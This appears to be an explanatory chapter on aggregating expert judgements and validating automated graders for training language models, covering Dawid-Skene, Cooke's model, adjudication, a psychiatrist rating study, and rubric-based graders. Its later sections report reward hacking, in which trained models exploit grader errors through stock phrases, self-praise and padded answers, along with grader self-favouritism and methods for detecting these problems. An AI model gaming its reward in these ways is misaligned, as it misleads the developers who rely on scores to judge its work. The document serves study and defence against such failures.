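The probability that the reply is unsafe is therefore 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021), or about 85%, although the majority called it safe. Dr Ahmed's verdict would outweigh the other two even at 78% accuracy. The result also depends on how common unsafe replies are. If only one in ten were unsafe, the same verdicts would give a probability of 38%, which is still high enough to justify a second look.

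This calculation needs the experts' accuracy, which a developer can measure with hidden questions that have known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without any known answers. They were working on errors in patient records. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that labelled video clips, sets out the method in four steps, which would look like this for the physicians:

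1. Take the majority verdict on each reply as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each physician's verdicts with the provisional answers, and work out how often that physician calls an unsafe reply safe and a safe reply unsafe.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is unsafe, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

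The general formula for step 3 is:

Probability that the true answer is k ∝ (share of items whose true answer is k) × (each expert's probability of giving their verdict when the true answer is k, all multiplied together)

The verdicts alone can provide evidence of who is right. Dr Brown and Dr Clark would each agree with Dr Ahmed 63.5% of the time but with each other only 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Dr Ahmed is the most accurate. On a very large set of replies, the first round would estimate Dr Ahmed's accuracy at 86% and the others' at 77%. When the other two outvoted Dr Ahmed, the method would at first give Dr Ahmed a 35% chance of being right. That chance would pass 50% in the fourth round, and the estimated accuracies would settle at 95%, 65% and 65% after a few hundred rounds. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", though a modern computer finishes it quickly.

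Keeping two error rates for each expert is useful because many experts err mostly in one direction. For example, a physician might catch only 60% of unsafe replies but wrongly flag just 2% of safe ones. An "unsafe" verdict from that physician multiplies the odds that the reply is unsafe by 30, while a "safe" verdict cuts them by only a bit more than half.

With little data, the method can conclude that an expert never makes a certain mistake. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes such estimates as implausible and offers a version that starts from a weak assumption about every expert. By default, it treats each expert as if they had already judged about eight cases of each kind and got 60% of them right. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports that a related method, MACE, also estimates how likely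 each annotator is to be a spammer. This could help with contractors who click through their work without paying attention.

The main danger is shared mistakes. If two experts learned the same error from the same textbook, the method treats their agreement as a sign of skill and rates anyone who disagrees as less reliable. Language models may also share mistakes, particularly if they learned from similar text. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine the verdicts of two language models, starting from 400 human labels. Starting from trusted labels is a sensible precaution, and with only two raters there is no majority to start from.

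Weighting experts' votes also helps little when the experts are about equally good. In HealthBench, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a weighted vote would probably give much the same result as an unweighted one.

Dawid–Skene needs several verdicts on each item, which many projects can't afford. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each annotator's skill while the model trains. It treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and learns how much weight to give each annotator's labels. On three collections of crowd workers' labels, this beat the best rival method by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The rivals included majority vote and Dawid–Skene where they applied. But the training labels came only from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers.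 Licensed physicians on a panel would differ much less in skill, so the gain would probably be smaller. The method also treats a well-founded minority opinion as a guess.

### Cooke's classical model

Some expert judgements are estimates of a number, such as how many of 1,000 patients taking warfarin and ibuprofen will have a serious bleed within a month. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts before combining their estimates. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

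Each expert gives three figures for every quantity: a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. They do this for the questions of interest and for calibration questions, typically about ten, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The calibration questions come from the experts' own field, because performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in that field.

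The truth should fall outside an expert's range about once in ten questions. An expert who meets that standard would still miss three or more in ten by chance 7% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The model uses this kind of probability as the expert's accuracy score. It multiplies that by a score for how narrow the ranges are, since a range of 0 to 1,000 bleeds would almost certainly contain the truth but is too wide to be useful. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

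In one application, nine specialists estimated the damage done by invasive species that ships had brought to the Great Lakes. The analysts weighted the specialists by their answers to calibration questions and gave weight to only two specialists. The weighted combination had an accuracy score of 0.928, compared with 0.044 when all nine counted equally. But the analysts used the same questions to measure accuracy, which favours the weighted combination.

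Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the experts' weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and scored the results on the rest. The weighted combinations scored better overall than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, as their average accuracy score was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54).

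The team also checked whether some experts had just been lucky. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy would have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

About three quarters of the experts gave ranges that failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. Asking experts which colleagues to trust doesn't seem to solve this. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another correlated with publications and years of experience, but not with performance.

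A developer who wants only a single best estimate can get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as the classical model's. Combining their full ranges with equal weights removed most of that gap, and by the paper's figures, using the classical model's weights reduced the error by only about another 12%. In one case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle of the combined ranges was close to 200 with either equal weights or the classical model's.

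Cooke is an author of both papers, so this evidence comes largely from the method's inventor. The method also takes time and needs an analyst who is comfortable with statistics. It is best suited to important numbers in a reference answer or a safety criterion. It can't help with questions like how warmly a chatbot should speak to a grieving user, because there are no calibration questions of that kind with correct answers.

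### Adjudication and the Delphi method

Combining verdicts by formula leaves out the experts' reasons. If only one of three specialists notices a tiny haemorrhage on an eye scan, the other two will probably change their minds once the first points it out.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, a Google-led team (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured what discussion adds when experts grade scans for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can destroy sight. Three retina specialists separately graded scans on a five-point scale, then discussed every disagreement until all three accepted one grade.

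The discussions changed the majority grade on 113 of 1,813 scans, 97 of them to a more severe grade. Of the 210 scans that the panel finally judged to show moderate or worse disease, individual specialists had found 74% to 82%, and majority voting had found 88%, missing 25. The final grades came from the same three people, so this doesn't prove that the changes were correct. But the reasons for disagreement were often visible on the scan. When the team compared the panel's grades with the majority grades of three general ophthalmologists, the most common causes of a mismatch were overlooked microaneurysms (small bulges in blood vessels) and dust or lens marks that looked like disease.

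The specialists also found that the official definitions did not make clear how to grade some borderline cases. Many of their early disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

The effect on the trained model is harder to judge. The team trained it on more than 1.6 million scans with ordinary grades, and used 3,737 adjudicated scans only to choose settings such as image resolution. The new model scored 0.986 for detecting moderate or worse disease, up from 0.942 for the earlier model, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But it also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, so the adjudicated grades can't explain all of the improvement. Krause and colleagues left the effect of training on adjudicated grades to future work.

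The clearest benefit of adjudication was better measurement. For mild or worse disease, sharper images seemed to improve the model by only about 1% when the team scored it against majority votes. Against the adjudicated grades, sharper images raised its score from 0.952 to 0.984. A developer who can adjudicate only a few thousand cases should therefore use those cases for testing and for choosing between versions of a system.

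In a discussion, a junior doctor may give way to a professor who is wrong. The Delphi method tries to prevent this by replacing the meeting with written rounds. Each expert gives a judgement and reasons, which an organiser circulates, usually without names. Everyone may then revise their answer. If the experts still disagree after several rounds, the organiser can combine their final answers by formula. Colson and Cooke warn that group methods can fail to overcome bad group dynamics, and anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to join a visible majority. It helps to keep the first-round answers and to ask anyone who changes their mind which argument persuaded them.

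### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

When specialists disagree about an eye scan, one can point to a lesion that another missed, but mental health support offers much less to point to. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (FAccT, 2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers.

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four chatbots (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message.

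The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, discussing what each score meant, rating practice answers and talking about where their ratings differed. Each then rated all the answers alone on eight scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers.

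| What the psychiatrists rated | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All ratings together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

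Under the guidelines the team used, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, so the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was poor on every scale. Part of the reason may be that the chatbots rarely gave dangerous answers. The psychiatrists' average scores on the two harm scales ranged from 3.9 to 4.8, and an intraclass correlation tends to be low when most answers are about equally good.

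The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD. Their ratings were on average 0.598 points from the three-person mean for answers about suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 points for answers about ADHD. The difference of 0.137 points is small but statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). The paper's abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed category, although the average was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations, at 0.602 points. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk and disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be.

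In 45- to 60-minute interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Expert C stressed that an answer suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores overall.

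The experts disagreed most about boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly told the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that Expert A scored at 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2.

### Why averaging can't settle a dispute over standards

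The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, given in the previous section, predicts the reliability of the average. For the psychiatrists' pooled ratings, averaging three experts gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525. Reaching 0.75, which the guidelines call excellent, would take about nine experts, and 32 for the boundaries scale alone.

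But the formula predicts only how stable the average would be, not whether it would be right. When Expert A scores an answer at 4 and Expert C scores it at 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive, and neither expert thinks that describes the answer. A larger panel's average would be more stable, but it would still depend on who was on the panel. It would be about 3.3 with six people like Expert A and three like Expert C, and about 2.7 with the proportions reversed.

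Averaging can also result in one side's standard being adopted without anyone having chosen it. Suppose Expert A gives an answer 4 with or without a disclaimer, while Expert C gives it 5 with one and 2 without. The average is 4.5 with the disclaimer and 3 without, so because Expert A is indifferent, training will push the model to add one every time, as Expert C prefers. Jafari and colleagues similarly call averaging a policy choice, since it determines which mistakes the system will make and who bears the risk.

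### How much of the dispute was about standards?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that better calibration couldn't have resolved it. The interviews only partly support this conclusion.

The boundaries scale probably caused some of the trouble. It describes a 2 as an answer that gives no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer with only the first fault has no clear score. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", so Expert C's strict reading seems closer to the written scale than Expert A's. A better rubric would have one criterion for whether the answer says it comes from an AI and another for whether it oversteps. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer met the first criterion, even if they disagreed about how many points that deserved.

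The rubric defines 5 as no harm, and Expert C gave the highest scores on both harm scales. But the paper interprets those scores as meaning that Expert C saw the most harm, and presents this as part of a coherent outlook. Either the paper misread the scale, or Expert C used it backwards and some of the disagreement was a simple mistake.

Because the sample had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, any difference between outlooks could just be a difference between three individuals. No one rated the same answer twice, so nobody knows how consistent each psychiatrist was. The psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards, and experts often describe their own reasoning inaccurately, as the soybean pathologists did.

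Ninety minutes for eight scales is about 11 minutes each. The paper raises a fair concern that longer sessions might produce conformity instead of independent judgement, but it also accepts that further calibration might have helped and calls for other teams to repeat the study. The results show that three qualified psychiatrists, after a reasonable amount of preparation, can give ratings too inconsistent to treat as the truth, though not how much of that inconsistency would remain with a clearer rubric.

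A developer can use a second round of rating to find out whether experts read the rubric differently or have different standards. The experts discuss their largest disagreements, rewrite the unclear criteria, then independently rate new answers and predict one another's scores. If Expert C correctly predicts that Expert A will give an answer a 4 but still gives it a 2, the two understand each other and have different standards. If the predictions are poor, the experts may still be reading the rubric differently.

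### Training on the spread of opinions

Developers can preserve disagreement by training a model on the share of experts who held each view. If seven of ten physicians approve of an answer, the model's target is 70% instead of "approved". *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls such targets soft labels. A grader trained this way can predict how divided experts would be about a new answer, and the developer can reward answers that nearly all of them would accept.

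Rankings can't easily preserve disagreement among experts. If experts split evenly between two replies, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same score, as it would if everyone found them equally good.

Measuring the spread of expert opinion also takes many experts. If one expert in five would object to an answer, a panel of three will include no one who objects about half the time. A developer with a limited budget could collect ten verdicts on each of a few hundred sensitive cases and fewer on everything else.

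Developers can also train a model to predict each expert's verdict separately. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe earlier work in which this did better than training on majority votes. They also describe jury learning, in which the developer decides afterwards whose predicted views should count. A hospital could then see how a panel made up mostly of emergency physicians would probably judge an answer, without recruiting one. But the predictions are limited by the data on each expert, and a handful of ratings is weak evidence of how someone would judge an unusual case.

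Strong disagreement can also be a reason for caution when the system is in use. Jafari and colleagues suggest more conservative behaviour or human review for the kinds of case that divide experts most. Conservative behaviour needs to be defined, though, because a chatbot that keeps refusing to talk about suicide may be what Expert B fears.

### Choosing a school of practice or writing a policy

Even when the training data faithfully records the dispute, a chatbot has to either include a disclaimer or leave it out. The developer can choose one school of practice and train on the judgements of experts who follow it. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, so that every rating is labelled with the rater's approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. This is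 harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which can't tell whether the next user is in crisis or just curious about coping strategies.

The alternative is a written policy. For example, it might require an AI replying to anyone who mentions suicide to state once that it is an AI, give a crisis line, and keep the conversation going. Experts then judge whether a reply follows the policy, even if they disagree with the policy. They should agree more often about that, and outsiders can read the policy and object to it. But a clear policy can still do harm, and no policy covers every case. Experts therefore need a way to report replies that follow the policy but would still be bad for the patient.

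Some disputes about standards are partly disputes about facts. With ethical oversight and suitable safeguards, a developer could measure whether a disclaimer makes distressed people leave the chat. If the disclaimer made no difference, Expert B would have less reason to object to Expert C's rule.

The remaining choice is a value judgement, such as how much risk of dependence on a chatbot to accept in order to reach people who have no therapist. Psychiatrists can explain the likely consequences, but their training doesn't entitle them to settle the question alone. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers, peer support workers and community health workers may see the matter differently, and that relying only on clinicians is itself a choice about whose views count. A clinic that deploys the system is responsible for its patients, so it should make the final decision after hearing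 from those groups. For a product sold to the general public, the developer will usually decide unless a regulator does. In either case, the organisation should publish the policy, say who helped write it and record the main objections, so that people who would have chosen differently know what they are using.

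## Checking the automated grader before and during training

Experts can't read every answer a model writes in training, so an automated grader has to apply their standard. Whole pieces of professional work are especially slow to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, found that experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. At that speed, 100,000 gradings would take about 90 people a year and cost $8.6 million at the wages OpenAI assumed.

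Experts grade a sample of answers, and the developer checks whether the automated grader gives the same verdicts. A grader that passes can be used in training. But training changes the answers the AI system gives, so experts need to grade new samples at intervals to check whether the grader is still accurate.

### Comparing the grader with experts

The test needs items that at least two experts have graded independently. The developer measures how often the grader agrees with an expert and how often the experts agree with each other. If the grader agrees with an expert 80% of the time, that is good if the experts also agree with each other 80% of the time, but poor if they agree 98% of the time.

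The items should be answers from the model that the developer is about to train, because the grader will have to catch that model's mistakes. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) did this for a system that analyses Chinese court cases. Three legal experts rated 200 of the model's analyses, and the team compared the experts' ratings with those of three candidate graders. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, matched the experts most closely. The better-known GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it was trained on less Chinese legal text.

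When a grader's agreement with experts is compared with the experts' agreement with each other, both should be measured against individual experts, because an average of several experts is easier to match. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) compared its graders with the average of two experts, and only for that reason did the graders appear to agree with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other.

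An easy standard for agreement can make a grader look even better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported how often a grader agreed with medical experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easier because, when experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either answer will match one of them.

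The developer should correct the grader's agreement with experts for chance. This doesn't always make the grader look worse. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a grader matched the experts' score exactly on a five-level scale only 66.7% of the time, but its weighted kappa was 0.84 because it was almost never off by more than one level. Pairs of experts had weighted kappas between 0.74 and 0.90.

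If experts hardly agree with each other, a grader's agreement with them is weak evidence that the grader is good. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader compared pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. The test also had only ten pairs of reports, so the confidence interval for the grader's agreement runs from 54% to 80%.

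Getting similar scores when a grader marks the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that the scores are right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small graders gave very similar scores each time they saw the same answer, but those scores were only weakly related to a human panel's ratings.

### False credit, missed credit and favouritism

A grader can give an answer credit it doesn't deserve or withhold credit it deserves. A single agreement figure doesn't show how common each error is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with the majority verdict of three stronger language models on 1,000 medical questions. The table gives each result as a share of all criteria.

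| Grader | Agreement | False credit | Missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B misses almost no credit because it passes nearly everything, which makes it useless for training. GPT-4o-mini's errors distort the reward more than its accuracy suggests. If an answer meets 30 of 100 criteria, a grader with GPT-4o-mini's error rates would credit about 33, about 10 of them wrongly. Nearly a third of the credit would be undeserved, even though the grader would be right on 83% of the criteria.

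The developer should also check whether the grader favours some model families over others. Language models tend to score their own writing more highly. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that later work linked this to how familiar the text is, as well as to which model family wrote it. Using a grader from another company may therefore reduce the problem without removing it. To measure it, the developer can subtract the experts' average score from the grader's average for each model family. The difference should be about the same for every family.

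The same subtraction works for length if the answers are sorted into short and long. A more direct test is to pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and check whether their scores rise. A grader that compares answers in pairs should also be given each pair in both orders, since some graders favour the first answer and others the second.

### GDPval and the grading of whole pieces of work

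GDPval tests a grader on one of the hardest kinds of judgement, deciding which of two finished pieces of professional work is better. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks took about seven hours on average to complete, and an average of five reviewers checked each one.

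For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's work with an AI model's, without labels. Patwardhan and colleagues had seven models attempt each of these tasks three times, and three professionals judged each attempt. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because some models' outputs were recognisable. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

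The team then trained a grader, built on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. A verdict counted as 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the human and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement was:

Agreement = average of (1 − the difference between the two verdicts)

Two experts would therefore score 0 if they chose opposite sides and 0.5 if only one of them chose a tie. By this measure, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time.

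The five-point gap is more substantial when compared with chance agreement, which would be at least 50% between two graders who favour each side equally often. Experts were therefore at most about 21 points above chance, and the grader about 16. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't calculate a kappa because they considered the usual statistics less directly applicable to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores like these, and its simplest version starts from the same agreement formula they used. On the figures they report, weighted kappa would be at most about 0.42 between experts and 0.31 between the grader and experts.

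Expert opinion is an unreliable standard here too. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they thought the model's version was better in about 23% of cases. They called about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, which could mean giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In a simple record of wins and losses, a catastrophic failure counts the same as a narrow loss over formatting.

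The average also hides a decline in the grader's agreement with experts as the models improved. Agreement was highest on the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, and particularly low on capable OpenAI models. The grader was itself an OpenAI model, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to the tendency of models to favour their own answers. A developer who tests a grader on a weak model's work and then trains a strong one may find that the grader becomes less reliable as the model improves.

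The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. Some required internet access, for example, and others required software the grader couldn't run. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental tool and still recommends grading by human experts.

### MKA and the grading of narrow criteria

A more recent grader did much better on a different kind of question. For *MKA*, a test from Google DeepMind (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), professionals wrote 200 tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts, maps and scans. The tasks average 71 criteria each, which usually state the expected value or feature. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, can open the finished files, look at the pages and check the formulas in a spreadsheet.

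Three experts independently judged one piece of AI work from each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. They agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts, and the grader agreed with them on 96.2%, with a kappa of 0.91. Singh and colleagues describe this as 96.4% of the experts' own level of agreement. But the grader disagreed with an expert 3.8% of the time, about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which the experts disagreed with each other.

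The grader tended to be too lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. It sometimes gave credit when the right value appeared in the work, even though the final answer was different. A model in training could exploit this by mentioning several possible values.

Singh and colleagues chose a grader from outside Google to avoid favouring Google's Gemini models. They also saw no sign that the grader favoured OpenAI's models, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. That is weak evidence, since Astra might have come last by a wider margin with a neutral grader. Comparing the grader's scores with experts' scores for each model would be a better check.

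GDPval and MKA gave such different results mainly because their graders had different tasks. An MKA grader might have to check whether a report gives a certain total within a stated tolerance, which almost any competent reader can do. An expert had already made the difficult judgement by deciding what the total should be and that it mattered. The agreement study also covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, which made the task easier. By contrast, GDPval's experts had to weigh accuracy, relevance, structure and style together.

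Narrow criteria can therefore make grading reliable without making the overall judgement valid. A report could pass 70 checks and still bury its main finding, or contain an invented figure that no criterion mentions. Singh and colleagues also used rubrics to score Gemini 4 Carbon's work on GDPval's tasks. The model scored about 88% whether or not it could view images, including images of its own finished pages. The researchers concluded that the important information in GDPval's files can be read as text. Another possible explanation is that the rubrics give too little weight to how a page looks, since formatting errors were the main reason GDPval's experts had rejected GPT-5's work.

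A developer can use narrow criteria for most of the reward and still ask experts for some overall comparisons. If the experts prefer one version of a model but another scores higher on the criteria, the criteria are probably missing something.

### Why training finds the grader's errors

Testing the grader on a fixed set of answers measures its accuracy only on answers like those. The model's answers will change during training, because the training method makes the model more likely to write whatever the grader rewards. If one answer in a thousand gets undeserved credit for a stock phrase, the model will use that phrase more often, and the error will become common.

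Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Errors that strike at random mostly slow the model down. For these, the strength of the training signal is roughly:

Signal = 1 − false-credit rate − missed-credit rate

The false-credit rate is the share of bad answers that the grader passes, and the missed-credit rate is the share of good answers that it fails. If both are 10%, the model learns at about 80% of full speed. If both are 50%, it learns nothing, and if both are above 50%, it learns the wrong thing. In one mathematics study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

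Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers planted an error that rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. Some real graders have similar weaknesses. One model learned to reply with little more than "Thought Process:", which its grader accepted as a correct answer, and eventually 94% of its outputs looked like this.

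A grader may become less reliable as answers improve, even if the model isn't exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing.

Most of this research concerns mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used the Qwen family, so the exact figures may not carry over to medicine or law. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a hidden bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time to a rubric-based reward, then tracked a small model during training. The table shows the training step at which exploitation became clear.

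| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A certain layout | 301 | Not exploited |

The model learned to earn a bonus sooner if the feature it rewarded was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers at first, so the model took much longer to learn to use it. A developer who stopped checking after 300 steps would have missed this change. In the medical run, the model scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training, 47.4% after training without a bonus, and 36.1% after training with the bonus for self-praise.

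Wang and colleagues also built a software agent that searches the training records for this kind of change. It compares early answers with later ones, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and looks for the step where the model began to rely on it. The best version's estimates of that step were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six cases. The model had learned a shortcut in all six, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The method uses few enough resources to run between expert checks.

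### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation in a more natural setting, with ordinary graders and no planted bonus. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, the team tested the model on the same 300 questions and asked how much of the credit it had just learned to earn was undeserved:

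Exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole reference panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader passes it now but failed it at the previous check. Suppose the grader newly credits the warfarin reply for warning about bleeding (weight 4), telling the daughter to ring today (3) and asking about black stools (2). If the panel finds that the reply never tells her to ring today, the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%.

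With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the credit the model was gaining was unearned.

Part of that rise may occur because a model that has already made most of the improvements it can has fewer real gains left to make, so errors account for more of the new credit even if the model exploits them no more than before. But a separate test suggests that quality did fall. The weakly graded medical model improved from 21.4% to 29.3% on HealthBench by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450 while its training reward kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. The strongly graded model reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of its gain.

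Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | What it could look like in the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a bleeding warning and a sign to look for, but the reply has only the warning |
| Treating something unsaid as said | 34.6% | The criterion requires advice to ring today, but the reply only says that doctors take this combination seriously |
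| Accepting a related point | 29.4% | The criterion requires the risk of combining the drugs, but the reply says that ibuprofen can upset the stomach |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Rubric authors can therefore prepare for them by splitting any criterion that joins two requirements. They can also have the grader quote the words that meet each criterion, which should make it harder to give credit for something that isn't in the reply.

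### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

Better grading reduced exploitation but didn't make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the same model before training. The panel of three language models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them.

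| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more false claims as well as more true ones. The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubric authors can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but they can't list every false statement a model might add.

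The instructions for judging without a rubric probably exaggerated the decline. The panel had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A neutral reader might have rated the long answers higher. Still, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, where penalties make up 22.5% of the rubrics' weight, compared with 1.02 on the other set. This fits the idea that rubrics need more penalties, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways and the team didn't directly test adding penalties.

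A length penalty would be a crude solution, since some questions need long answers. It would be better to have experts read the model's new answers during training and add criteria for the faults they find.

### How far to trust a reference panel of models

No human experts took part in any of the comparisons above. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The exploitation rate therefore measures how often three strong models unanimously reject what a training grader accepts, and doesn't directly measure how often a physician would reject it.

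Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science. The panel members' macro F1 scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3, which is similar to the level of agreement between experts in other studies. But the strong training grader, which the panel was supposed to check, scored just as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science.

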